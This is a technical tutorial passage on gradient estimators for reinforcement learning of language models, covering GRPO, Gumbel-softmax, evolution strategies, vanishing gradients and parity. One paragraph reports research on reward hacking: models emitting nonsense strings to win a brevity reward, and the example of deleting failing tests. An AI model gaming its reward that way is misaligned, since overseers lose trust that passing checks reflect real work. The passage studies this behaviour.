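Some tasks are harder than others, so training a language model needs a different baseline for each prompt. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm, trains a second network to predict the expected reward. Group-relative methods instead sample several attempts at the same prompt and compare their rewards.

The leave-one-out version subtracts from each reward the average reward of the other attempts in the group. Say the coding agent makes eight attempts at one bug and five succeed. Each success has a weight of $1 - 4/7 = 0.43$, and each failure has a weight of $0 - 5/7 = -0.71$. The weight multiplies the score function of every token in the attempt. The estimate stays unbiased because the average subtracted from an attempt's reward doesn't depend on that attempt. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (Butt, Kwiatkowski et al., 2025) used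 this method on mathematics problems, with 32 attempts for each of two prompts per update.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, subtracts the average of the whole group, including the attempt itself. This only multiplies the weights by 7/8. In its usual form, GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which is 0.48 here, so the weights become 0.77 and $-1.29$. Like PPO, it clips updates to limit how far the policy moves at once.

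The division changes what training maximises. If the agent fixes a bug with probability $q$, the standard deviation of a large group's rewards is close to $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, so the estimated gradient for that bug is about

$$\frac{\nabla q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}} = \nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{q}\,\big).$$

A small gain in the success rate $q$ counts about five times as much for a bug the agent already fixes 99% of the time as for one it fixes half the time. A higher success rate on any one bug is still better, but the agent may trade success on one bug against success on another differently than it would if it maximized the average success rate. When all the attempts in a group earn the same reward, the group contributes nothing to the update.

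### Reparameterisation

If the reward is differentiable, an agent can use its slope to find which way to move, even from a single attempt. Reparameterisation, also called the pathwise method, makes this possible by expressing the random choice as a differentiable function of the parameters and some noise whose distribution doesn't depend on them.

Suppose a robot pushes with force $x = \mu + \varepsilon$, where $\mu$ is the parameter and $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, and its reward is $-x^2$. For any fixed $\varepsilon$, the derivative of the reward with respect to $\mu$ is $-2(\mu+\varepsilon)$. At $\mu = 1$, this derivative averages $-2$, the true slope, with a variance of 4. The score-function estimate, $-x^2\,\varepsilon$, has the same average but a variance of 30. If the noise has standard deviation 0.1 instead, the variance of the derivative falls to 0.04.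 The variance of the score-function estimate rises to 114, because the slope is then estimated from tiny differences between rewards.

The method fails for discrete choices. The coding agent could draw a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and use A if $u < p$. But for any fixed $u$, the reward is a step function of $\theta$, with slope zero almost everywhere. Averaging these slopes gives 0 instead of 0.125, because $\theta$ affects the reward only by moving the step, which the slopes don't measure.

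### Gumbel-softmax and its temperature

Gumbel-softmax replaces the step with a slope. It starts from an exact way of sampling: add independent Gumbel noise to each logit and pick the largest total. This picks each option with exactly its softmax probability. The method then proceeds as follows:

1. Draw the noise. With two options only the difference between the two draws matters, and it equals $L = \log\frac{u}{1-u}$ for a uniform $u$. The exact rule is to use A if $\theta + L > 0$.
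2. Replace this rule with a fraction, $b = 1/(1+e^{-(\theta+L)/T})$, where $T > 0$ is the temperature. If $\theta + L = 0.5$, then $b$ is 0.62 at $T = 1$, 0.73 at $T = 0.5$ and 0.99 at $T = 0.1$.
3. Compute the reward at $b$ and differentiate through it, as in reparameterisation.

The third step needs a reward for "62% method A", and no test suite can provide one. Someone has to invent a function that agrees with the real rewards at $b = 0$ and $b = 1$. The simplest is $0.3 + 0.5\,b$. With that function, the estimates at $\theta = 0$ behave like this:

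| Temperature | Average estimate (true slope 0.125) | Standard deviation of one estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.107 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.124 | 0.30 |

Lowering the temperature reduces the bias but raises the variance, because almost every sample then has a slope near zero and a few have very large ones. Engineers often start with a high temperature and lower it during training.

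### Straight-through estimation

A straight-through estimator uses a discrete choice to compute the reward, but treats that choice as continuous when it computes the derivative. For the coding agent, it samples $b = 1$ (use A) or $b = 0$ (use B), takes the slope of the reward at that $b$, and multiplies it by the derivative of $p$, as if $b$ were $p$.

With the invented reward $0.3 + 0.5\,b$, the slope is always 0.5, so every estimate at $\theta = 0$ is $0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.125$, which is correct and has no variance. But $0.3 + 0.5\,b^3$ also matches the real rewards, 0.3 and 0.8. Its slope is $1.5\,b^2$, so the estimate is $1.5 \times 0.25 = 0.375$ after choosing A and 0 after choosing B. The average is 0.1875, which is 50% larger than the true gradient.

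The error can even give the estimate the wrong sign. The function $0.3 - 0.5\,b + 3b^2 - 2b^3$ also equals 0.3 at $b = 0$ and 0.8 at $b = 1$, but its slope at both ends is $-0.5$. The straight-through estimate is therefore $-0.125$ every time, and training moves the agent towards the worse method. More samples don't help, because the error comes from how the function is defined for $b$ between 0 and 1, and the agent never uses those values.

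The estimator is more reasonable when the discrete choice is inside a network and the later layers give a sensible slope between the discrete values. Rounding a network's parameters to a few levels is a typical case. A parameter of 0.31 rounded to 0.3 behaves much like an unrounded one, so ignoring the rounding does little harm.

Expert routing is another discrete choice inside a network. Many large language models contain layers in which a small router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Mixtral 8x7B, for example, picks two of eight. The usual solution is to multiply each chosen expert's output $E_i(x)$ by the router's weight $g_i$ for it,

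$$y = \sum_{i\ \text{chosen}} g_i\,E_i(x),$$

and to differentiate this ordinary sum. If an expert with weight 0.6 improves the prediction, the gradient raises its weight. This derivative ignores what happens when a slight change in the router's numbers swaps one expert for another, so the router gets no direct evidence about what an unchosen expert would have done. The omission matters little if the swapped experts do about equally well. Engineers often add a term to the loss that spreads tokens among the experts, because an expert that receives no tokens doesn't learn.

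### Continuous "soft" tokens

A language model usually reasons by writing out discrete tokens. In soft thinking, it instead feeds itself an average of the vectors that represent the tokens, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. The reasoning is then continuous and differentiable, but also deterministic. *Multiplex Thinking* (2026) points out that determinism leaves reinforcement learning with no alternative lines of reasoning to try.

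Engineers could differentiate through the whole chain of reasoning instead, but that takes a lot of memory. According to Butt and colleagues, it limited an earlier method to six continuous tokens. They therefore add Gaussian noise to each averaged vector and use the score-function estimator. If $h$ is the average and $\tilde h$ the noisy version, then

$$\log \pi(\tilde h) = -\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\|\tilde h - h\|^2 + \text{constant},$$

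where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. This is easy to differentiate, and the extra cost is small enough to train with hundreds of soft tokens. So even though the reasoning is continuous, the method doesn't differentiate the reward, which comes from a program that checks the final answer.

Butt and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With one answer per problem, the model reached 75.9% accuracy after training with ordinary tokens and 77.2% after training with soft tokens, a difference within the variation between runs. The gap was clearer when they counted a problem as solved if any of 32 sampled answers was right. By that measure, the model scored 96.8% before training, 94.1% after training with ordinary tokens, and 97.9% after training with soft tokens.

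An 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 44.4% on MATH-500 before it was trained on GSM8K, an easier set of problems. After training with ordinary tokens it scored only 20.2%, and after training with soft tokens it scored 44.7%, so for single answers soft training mostly avoided damage. When Butt and colleagues trained the smaller Llama on the MATH problems themselves, ordinary training did better, reaching 49.1% compared with 44.5% for soft training. In all these tests the trained models reasoned with ordinary tokens, which generally worked best however the model had been trained.

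*SofT-GRPO* (2025) adds Gumbel noise to the token probabilities instead and applies Gumbel-softmax. The result is always a weighted average of real token vectors, whereas Gaussian noise can push a vector outside the region covered by the model's training.

### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies put the randomness in the parameters instead of the actions. They add Gaussian noise to all the parameters, measure the reward of each perturbed copy, and move the original towards the copies that did well. If $f(\theta)$ is the reward with parameters $\theta$, then

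$$J_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_v\,[f(\theta+\sigma v)], \qquad \nabla J_\sigma(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}_v\,[\,v\,f(\theta+\sigma v)\,],$$

where each entry of $v$ is standard Gaussian noise. This is the score-function estimator again, applied to a distribution over parameters. As Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, explain, $J_\sigma$ is smooth even if $f$ has jumps.

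The technique can therefore train the deterministic coding agent, which always takes the higher-scored method. At $\theta = 0$ with $\sigma = 1$, positive values of $v$ lead to A and negative ones to B, so the average of $v\,f$ is $0.8 \times 0.399 - 0.3 \times 0.399 \approx 0.20$. This slope differs from the logistic curve's 0.125 because $J_\sigma$ smooths the jump with a different curve.

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied this to whole language models with up to 8 billion parameters. In each step they made 30 perturbed copies and had every copy answer with its most probable tokens. They rescaled the 30 rewards to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and used them to weight the perturbations. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining a few given numbers to reach a target, the average gain across seven models was 36.4 percentage points, compared with 21.4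 for the better of two GRPO settings and 17.9 for PPO.

*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result with another implementation of GRPO. It compares the two methods on two small models and four tasks, and GRPO did better in seven of the eight comparisons.

| Model on Countdown | Evolution strategies, Qiu and colleagues | GRPO (best setting), Qiu and colleagues | Evolution strategies, Abdi and colleagues | GRPO, Abdi and colleagues |
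|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 37.3% | 14.8% | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 16.8% | 14.5% | 15.2% | 37.6% |

On the Llama model, evolution strategies scored about the same in both studies, while GRPO's score more than doubled in the second. Much of the advantage evolution strategies had in the first study may therefore have come from weak GRPO runs, although Qiu and colleagues did tune GRPO separately for each model. Abdi and colleagues describe the two methods as within 3 to 4 points of each other, but their Llama result on Countdown shows a gap of 22 points.

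They also found that evolution strategies damaged earlier skills. While the Qwen model trained on Countdown, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, fell about 10% below its best value. Accuracy stayed stable under GRPO. After 500 steps, evolution strategies had moved the parameters about a thousand times as far as GRPO had. This evidence of forgetting comes from one model and one older skill.

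Qiu and colleagues claim that evolution strategies are also less prone to reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend. When they rewarded a model for short answers, GRPO with little or no penalty for drifting from the original model sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols. Evolution strategies didn't produce them in four runs without that penalty. They suggest that, under evolution strategies, a hack scores well only if it works for a whole neighbourhood of parameters. That would discourage fragile hacks, but a hack that works throughout the neighbourhood, such as deleting the failing tests, would still be rewarded.

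Surprisingly, 30 copies are enough to train billions of parameters. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* that for every unit a step moves a 7-billion-parameter model in the useful direction, it moves the model about $\sqrt{7\times10^9/30} \approx 15{,}000$ units in irrelevant ones. Training works anyway because most of those directions barely affect the reward. Averaging more copies shrinks the irrelevant movement without changing the useful part, so beyond a certain number, adding copies helps little. Dailey and colleagues also cite a finding from *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) that the models' total drift matches a random walk to within a few per cent, which fits the large movements that Abdi and colleagues measured.

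In the runs that Dailey and colleagues studied, the original model kept improving even when all 30 copies did worse than it. A one-parameter example shows how this can happen. Let the reward be $x - 5x^2$ and start at $x = 0$, where the reward is 0. Copies at $x = 1$ and $x = -1$ get $-4$ and $-6$. Both do worse than the original, but the copy at $x = 1$ does better than the other, so the update increases $x$. A small step to $x = 0.1$ raises the reward to 0.05. Larger perturbations reduce the copies' rewards more because of curvature, but they also make differences between copies easier to distinguish from evaluation noise. On small Sudoku puzzles, training worked better with perturbations of size 0.001 than 0.0001, although the smaller perturbations produced better copies.

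The number of copies a model needs varies. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model with 0.5 billion parameters got worse late in training with 8 or 16 copies but kept improving with 32 or 64. For models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, 16, 32 and 64 copies gave similar results.

Running all the copies takes the most computation. Sarkar and colleagues reduce this by building each matrix of noise from two thin matrices, so that a layer with 4,096 rows and columns needs as few as 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. With large populations, this made training billion-parameter models about a hundred times faster. They also trained a small language model from scratch using only integer arithmetic, with up to 1,048,576 copies per step. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate that for a layer of width 4,096, the thin matrices add only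 0.098% to the sampling variance if the reward is locally close to linear. They also tested evaluating each perturbation once, with a leave-one-out baseline, instead of the usual two times, once added and once subtracted. With equal training time, the single evaluation did significantly better in 11 of 14 settings and significantly worse in none.

### Choosing an estimator

Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, judge estimators by whether they converge with more samples, whether they are right on average, how much they vary and how much computation they take. For the methods here, the comparison looks like this:

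| Method | Bias | Variance | Main cost | Must the reward be differentiable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score function | none | high, lower with a baseline | many attempts | no |
| Reparameterisation | none | usually low | differentiating through the reward | yes, and the choice must be continuous |
| Gumbel-softmax | falls with the temperature | rises as the temperature falls | differentiating through the reward | yes, including at mixtures of options |
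| Straight-through | unknown size, possibly the wrong sign | often low | differentiating through the reward | yes, at the discrete options |
| Evolution strategies | none for $J_\sigma$, which differs from $J$ | high | running many copies of the model | no |

With only a few options, these techniques may be unnecessary. The coding agent's engineers could try both methods on every bug and weight each result by the probability that the agent would choose that method. This removes the noise that comes from choosing a method at random.

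The choice of estimator depends first on whether the reward has a useful derivative. A test suite's result or a human's verdict has none, which leaves the score-function estimator and evolution strategies. The score-function estimator is the natural choice if the policy already samples its actions, as language models do. Evolution strategies make sense if the policy is deterministic, if some part of the model can't be differentiated, or if there isn't enough memory to compute gradients. If the reward is differentiable and the actions are continuous, reparameterisation usually needs far fewer samples than either. Gumbel-softmax and straight-through estimation suit discrete choices inside a network, where the later layers supply a derivative. Engineers can check either one for bias by comparing it with the score-function estimator on a small version of the problem, where they can draw enough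 samples to detect a difference.

The choice of estimator also affects what we can say about a finished system's training. "It was trained to maximise the pass rate" is accurate for the plain score-function estimator with a leave-one-out baseline, but only approximately true if the engineers divided by the group's standard deviation, used Gumbel-softmax at a fixed temperature or perturbed the parameters. With a straight-through estimator and several parameters, the updates may not be the gradient of any function.

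## Recognising when the gradient says nothing or does not exist

Even an unbiased estimator is of little use if the gradient is almost zero, hardly depends on what the agent is supposed to learn, or doesn't exist. Training stalls or becomes erratic in each case, but the causes and remedies differ. Training can also stall when the gradient is informative but the engineers have too few samples to estimate it.

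### Flat regions

The coding agent learns from differences between its attempts. If almost all its attempts at a bug fail, it has almost nothing to learn from. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a bound that makes this precise. For a single prompt, let $V(\theta)$ be the model's expected reward and $\sigma_r$ the standard deviation of the reward over the outputs it might produce. If rewards lie between $-1$ and 1, then

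$$\|\nabla V(\theta)\| \le 6\,L\,c\,\sigma_r^{2/3},$$

where $L$ is the length of the output in tokens and $c$ limits how fast the logits can change with the parameters. A small spread of rewards therefore forces a small gradient, however low the expected reward is.

The score-function estimator explains why:

1. Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the gradient, so $\nabla V = \mathbb{E}\big[(r - V)\,\nabla\log P_\theta\big]$.
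2. With a softmax, each token adds a vector of length at most $\sqrt2\,c$ to the score function, so the score function of a whole output has length at most $\sqrt2\,L\,c$.
3. The average distance between $r$ and $V$ is at most $\sigma_r$. The gradient's length is therefore at most $\sqrt2\,L\,c\,\sigma_r$, which is slightly stronger than the published bound.

Suppose an agent fixes a bug with probability $q = 1/10{,}000$, and a single parameter $\theta$ sets $q = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The slope of $q$ with respect to $\theta$ is $q(1-q) \approx 0.0001$. With a step size of 1, gradient ascent on $q$ needs about 10,000 steps to reach a half, even if every gradient is exact. Supervised training, which shows the agent a correct fix and raises $\log q$, starts with a slope of $1-q \approx 1$ and needs about 10 steps. Razin and colleagues prove a similar gap for linear models. Reinforcement learning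 takes time at least proportional to $1/\sigma_r^2$, where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the reward, while supervised training takes time at most proportional to $\log(1/\sigma_r)$. In this example, $1/\sigma_r^2$ is about 10,000.

A larger step size would help if the agent trained on this bug alone, but not if it also trains on easier ones. The slope for a bug that the agent fixes half the time is 0.25, which is 2,500 times as steep as the slope for the hard bug, so a step large enough for the hard bug would be far too large for the easier one. Adam, the usual optimiser, doesn't solve this because it rescales the total gradient over many prompts, and the hard prompt's share of that total stays negligible.

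Razin and colleagues looked for this problem in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using the small language models GPT-2 and T5. Three of the datasets contained many prompts on which the rewards were low and had almost no spread. In one of them, NarrativeQA, the model often continued the text it was supposed to answer questions about. Reinforcement learning tended to change the reward less on prompts with less initial spread (a correlation of 0.48 between spread and change), while supervised training showed almost no such pattern (0.05).

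That result might have come from unlucky sampling, so they also built classification tasks small enough to compute the gradient exactly. They first trained a network to divide its probability among several labels for each image or sentence, then rewarded a label outside that set. Reinforcement learning with exact gradients still failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time, while supervised training reached it quickly. The objective itself was nearly flat, so more samples would not have helped.

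On NarrativeQA, reinforcement learning alone reached an average training reward of 0.10. Raising the learning rate, sampling more randomly or adding a bonus for varied outputs lowered the reward to between 0.01 and 0.08. Supervised training followed by reinforcement learning reached 0.54. A supervised phase with 40% of the usual steps and 1% of the labelled prompts still led to 96% of the final reward that a full phase gave. These were small models, and none of the rewards came from human feedback. A larger model will succeed at more prompts at the start, but the bound applies to it as well. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the shortage of rewards as especially severe when a domain or style of reasoning is new to the model.

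### Groups without signal

With pass-or-fail rewards, all $G$ attempts in a group earn the same reward, and so contribute nothing to a GRPO update, with probability

$$q^G + (1-q)^G,$$

as *Stable-MM-R1* (2026) states.

| Chance of success | No signal, groups of 8 | No signal, groups of 16 | No signal, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.8% | 0.003% | almost never |
| 1 in 10 | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
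| 1 in 100 | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.4% |

A bug that the agent fixes 99 times in 100 gives the same figures as one that it fixes once in 100. For the 1-in-10,000 bug, the agent makes about 10,000 attempts, or 625 groups of 16, for every group that contains a success. With a leave-one-out baseline, that group gives an estimate of $1/16$, which is 625 times the true slope, and the other groups give 0. The estimates average out to the true slope, but hardly any single estimate is close to it. Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the nonzero estimate about four times larger.

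A popular response is dynamic sampling, introduced by the training method DAPO, which discards groups in which all attempts succeed or all fail and draws other prompts until the batch is full. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that the discarded share grows during training as the model learns to solve more prompts on every attempt, then levels off because some prompts continue to produce both successes and failures. According to *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026), discarding groups stabilises training, but generating the discarded attempts still uses compute.

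Discarding groups without mixed results may add little on its own. In an experiment in *Follow the Mixed Groups* (2026), a version of GRPO that discarded these groups but still drew its questions uniformly performed about as well as plain GRPO. This makes sense because these groups contribute nothing to the gradient even when kept. For a given number of attempts, discarding them leaves the same useful groups, divided among fewer updates.

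Choosing better prompts beforehand can save attempts. *Where Groups Split* (2026) predicts which prompts will produce mixed groups and uses those for training, leaving GRPO otherwise unchanged. This improved on uniform sampling in mathematics and logic, for models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* also filters prompts in advance, keeping those with an intermediate predicted chance of success. Another method surveyed in *EP-GRPO* (2026) produces a non-zero update from a unanimous group by weighting tokens according to how uncertain the model was about them. However, the rewards in such a group still contain no information about which attempt was better.

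None of the filters would teach the agent to fix the 1-in-10,000 bug. They would skip it.

### Whether reinforcement learning goes beyond the base model

If a prompt gives a signal only when the model sometimes succeeds at it, reinforcement learning might just make the model's existing successes more frequent. Researchers disagree about whether this training can take a model beyond what it could produce before.

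One way to test this is to give both models many tries at each problem. In the GSM8K runs of Butt and colleagues, described earlier, training with ordinary tokens slightly lowered the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 32 tries. Training can lower this share even while it improves single-try accuracy. Suppose a base model solves every problem 20% of the time, so that it solves 99.9% of problems at least once in 32 tries. If training makes it always solve 80% of the problems and never solve the rest, its single-try accuracy rises to 80%, but its 32-try score falls to 80%. Training with soft tokens slightly raised the 32-try score, so the loss isn't inevitable.

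However, success on easy problems can transfer to hard ones. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) study a task of following a path through a graph, which their model can't solve without writing out intermediate steps. They prove that rewarding only the final answer can teach the model to move through the graph one vertex at a time, and that this strategy extends to longer paths. The training data must contain enough simple examples, which need fewer steps, because learning becomes infeasible if they are too rare.

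Multi-step problems show why simple examples matter so much. Suppose a model gets each step right 10% of the time. It solves a four-step problem once in 10,000 attempts, and 99.8% of groups of 16 attempts give no signal. It solves one-step problems 10% of the time, so 81% of groups give a signal. If training on one-step problems raises its accuracy to 90% per step, it solves the four-step problem 66% of the time, and only about 0.1% of groups give no signal.

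Whether this counts as going beyond the base model depends on how many samples we allow. A softmax gives every text a positive probability, so the base model could already have produced the four-step solution. It would have had a 0.3% chance of doing so in 32 attempts and a 63% chance in 10,000. If we tested it with 32 attempts, we would therefore conclude that training had added a new ability, but with 100,000 we would conclude that training had made an existing one more frequent. Under either description, the increase from 1 in 10,000 to 66% matters to someone who deploys the model.

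Neither result settles what happens in the largest systems, because the theorem concerns a one-layer linear transformer (a simplified version of the network behind language models) on a synthetic task, and the GSM8K result comes from one small model. The two results are compatible, since training on problems of similar difficulty could narrow a model's range, while training on a well-chosen mixture could extend it.

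### Hidden structure

Flatness comes from a lack of variation in the rewards, but a gradient can also be uninformative when the rewards vary a great deal. Suppose a program has 30 configuration flags and crashes whenever an odd number of flags from some unknown subset are on. A network has to predict crashes from the flags. Flipping any flag in the subset changes the answer, so if the subset has at least two flags, no single flag predicts a crash better than chance, and neither do all but one of the subset's flags together.

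This is a parity function. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, prove that its gradient is almost the same whichever subset is the right one. Let $h(x)$ be 1 or $-1$ according to the parity of the hidden subset, $p_w(x)$ the network's prediction with parameters $w$, and $d$ the number of bits. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient is

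$$\nabla F_h(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[p_w(x)\,\nabla p_w(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[h(x)\,\nabla p_w(x)\big].$$

Only the second term depends on the target, and we can bound its typical size:

1. The second term measures how strongly $h$ correlates with each entry of $\nabla p_w$.
2. There are $2^d$ subsets and therefore $2^d$ parity functions. Over uniformly random inputs, any two of them are uncorrelated.
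3. A function can't correlate strongly with many uncorrelated functions at once. If we add up its squared correlations with all the parities, the total is just the function's own mean square.
4. The average squared length of the second term, over all possible targets, is therefore at most $G^2/2^d$, where $G^2$ is the mean squared length of $\nabla p_w$.

With 30 flags, the part of the gradient that depends on the target typically has a length of at most $G/32{,}768$. If each example adds noise of about size $G$, distinguishing that part from the noise takes about a billion examples. With 100 flags, that part is smaller than $G$ by a factor of about $10^{15}$, and rounding in 32-bit arithmetic would erase it. The argument holds for every network architecture.

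Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer, large enough to represent every parity. Accuracy fell as they increased the number of bits, and at around 30 bits the network did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

An agent that earns a reward for each correct crash prediction would face the same problem, but its training statistics would look normal. Random guesses are right half the time, so almost every group of 16 has mixed results and produces a sizeable update, but together these updates don't improve the agent. Filters that look for prompts with intermediate success rates would select these prompts.

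### What intermediate steps change

Splitting the parity into small steps restores the gradient signal. To find the parity of eight bits, one can take the parity of each of four pairs, then pair up the results and repeat until one value remains. Each step needs the parity of only two values. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) analyse a one-layer transformer that writes out these steps.

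There are $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ ways to choose 32 of 64 input bits, but only 2,016 ways to choose two. By the same averaging argument, the informative part of the gradient is at most about $G/1{,}400{,}000{,}000$ for a typical subset of 32 bits, compared with $G/45$ for a pair. Kim and Suzuki prove that a single gradient update is enough if the loss includes every intermediate result and the model receives the correct earlier results while it trains on later ones.

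The experiments used hidden subsets of 8, 16 and 32 bits out of 64, with 100,000 examples. For 32 bits, a model trained only on the final answer stopped improving almost immediately. A model trained on the steps, with correct earlier results supplied, solved the problem. When the model had to use its own earlier results, mistakes accumulated and training became unstable. A filter that blocked later steps until the earlier ones became informative fixed this.

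Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues found a similar advantage with images. Each input was a set of $k$ pictures, each showing a line, and the label depended on whether the number of lines sloping one way was odd or even. They trained one network for 20,000 iterations on the final label alone, and another for 2,500 iterations on both the label and the slope of each line. The first network fell further behind as $k$ grew, and at large enough $k$ it made no progress.

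Later theory extends the result. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) shows that reinforcement learning can also learn all the steps of a parity in one update if each step earns its own reward. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) shows that a network with $\log_2 k$ layers learns to do the steps internally when trained in stages. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a better guarantee for learning the parity of all the input bits with written steps than without them.

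However, someone has to supply the intermediate labels, and for a hidden parity that person must already know the subset. The remedy is more useful for tasks such as mathematics, where people can check a line of working without knowing the final answer. Ran-Milo and colleagues' graph task needs no labels for the steps, but needs easier versions of the same problem.

The essay *the subset parity learning problem much more than you wanted* reports that most machine-learning researchers its author has met don't know the impossibility result, and that some who do believe a new architecture has got round it. A new architecture alone can't change the bound, but using the data differently can. Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, finds the subset from a number of examples roughly proportional to $d$. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*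 (2020) points out that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues didn't prove that stochastic gradient descent, which computes gradients from individual examples or small batches, can't learn parity. The right algorithm can reconstruct the subset from the gradients on individual examples. Kim and Suzuki's version of the impossibility theorem likewise covers gradients averaged over the data, and assumes that an adversary may add a small error to each one. It is strong evidence that ordinary training will fail on random parities, but it doesn't rule out every method that uses derivatives.

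### Corners in neural networks

The gradient existed in the cases so far, but many neural networks aren't differentiable everywhere, because they use ReLU, the function $\max(0,x)$, which has a corner at 0. The policy's probabilities can therefore have corners, and so can $J$, whose gradient doesn't exist at those points.

At a corner, mathematicians replace the derivative with a set of slopes called a generalised derivative. It contains the limits of the slopes at nearby points and every value between them. For ReLU at 0 it is the interval from 0 to 1, and for $|x|$ at 0 it is the interval from $-1$ to 1. Training software picks one value, usually 0 for ReLU.

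The slope that software assigns at a corner can produce a wrong gradient. The function $\max(0,x) - \max(0,-x)$ is just $x$, with slope 1 everywhere, but software that uses a slope of 0 at the corner of each term returns 0 at $x = 0$. Such errors seldom matter, because a locally Lipschitz function is differentiable almost everywhere, and parameters that start at random values and move in noisy steps almost never land exactly on a corner.

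Corners affect the last stage of training. If we minimise $|x|$ with a fixed step size of 0.1, starting from 0.03, $x$ moves to $-0.07$, then back to 0.03, and alternates between the two forever. The slope stays at 1 or $-1$ up to the minimum, so the steps don't shrink by themselves. Engineers solve this by lowering the step size over time. The flat half of ReLU usually causes more trouble than its corner, because a unit whose input is negative on every training example has zero gradient and stops learning.

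### Fractal landscapes

A much worse loss of smoothness can occur when an agent controls a physical system for a long time. Consider a point on a line between $-1$ and 1, with a controller that doubles its position at every step until it reaches the edge. The cost at each step is the distance from 0, and the discount is 0.9. If the point starts exactly at 0, it stays there and the total cost is 0. For other starting positions, the costs are:

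| Starting position | Steps to reach the edge | Total discounted cost | Cost divided by starting position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | 3.93 | 3,930 |
| 0.000001 | 20 | 1.38 | 1,380,000 |
| 0.000000001 | 30 | 0.48 | 481,000,000 |

Each time the starting position shrinks by a factor of 1,000, the cost falls by a factor of only about 2.9. The last column grows without limit, whereas it would approach the slope at 0 if there were one.

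Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, from which this example comes, generalise it with the Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$. This is the rate at which small differences grow, so that a difference of $\delta$ becomes about $\delta e^{\lambda t}$ after $t$ steps. In the example, $\lambda = \log 2 \approx 0.69$. Let $\gamma$ be the discount. The derivation goes as follows:

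1. A difference of size $\delta$ becomes large after about $T = \log(1/\delta)/\lambda$ steps.
2. After that, the two trajectories are unrelated, and their costs differ by an amount that doesn't depend on $\delta$.
3. Discounting multiplies the costs from step $T$ onwards by $\gamma^T$, which equals $\delta^{\alpha}$ with
$$\alpha = \frac{-\log\gamma}{\lambda}.$$

The same reasoning applies to a small change in the policy's parameters, since it causes a small difference in the first action, which then grows. If differences grow faster than the discount shrinks them ($\lambda > -\log\gamma$), Wang and colleagues prove that

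$$|J(\theta') - J(\theta)| \le C\,\|\theta'-\theta\|^{\alpha}$$

for $\theta'$ near $\theta$ and some constant $C$. An exponent of 1 would make this a Lipschitz bound. With a discount of 0.9 and errors that double at each step, $\alpha = 0.105/0.693 \approx 0.15$. With a discount of 0.99, which is more common in practice, it is about 0.015, so a change that is 1,000 times smaller can have about 90% of the effect.

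In the example, the objective has a single sharp point at 0. In a chaotic system, nearby trajectories separate almost wherever they start, and the objective can be fractal, meaning jagged at every magnification. It may then have no usable slope on either side of a point, unlike $|x|$ at its corner.

The theorem guarantees a minimum amount of smoothness, and the actual objective may be smoother. If the cost is constant, for instance, $J$ is flat however chaotic the system is. An exponent below 1 in the formula is therefore a warning, and confirming it requires measuring the objective. Wang and colleagues sample many parameter values at random around the current ones and measure the variance of $J$. If $J$ is Lipschitz, halving the spread of the parameters divides this variance by at least about four. On a log-log plot of variance against spread, this is a slope of 2, and an exponent of $\alpha$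 generally gives a slope of $2\alpha$.

The measured slope for a simple pendulum was 1.98. For the acrobot, a chaotic two-link pendulum with a motor at the middle joint, the estimated exponent was 0.43 at a discount factor of 0.9. The objective for a simulated one-legged hopper, along the direction tested, was nearly straight at a discount factor of 0.8 and very rough at 0.99.

Wang and colleagues note that if the system's dynamics are differentiable, $J$ can fail to be smooth only when the number of steps is infinite. With finitely many steps the derivative exists, but it may be useless. In the doubling example, the discounted cost at step 100 has a slope of $1.8^{100} \approx 3 \times 10^{25}$ at 0, and that slope describes the cost only for starting positions within about $10^{-30}$ of 0. An engineer who can't make changes that small to the starting position would see the same behaviour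 as if there were no derivative.

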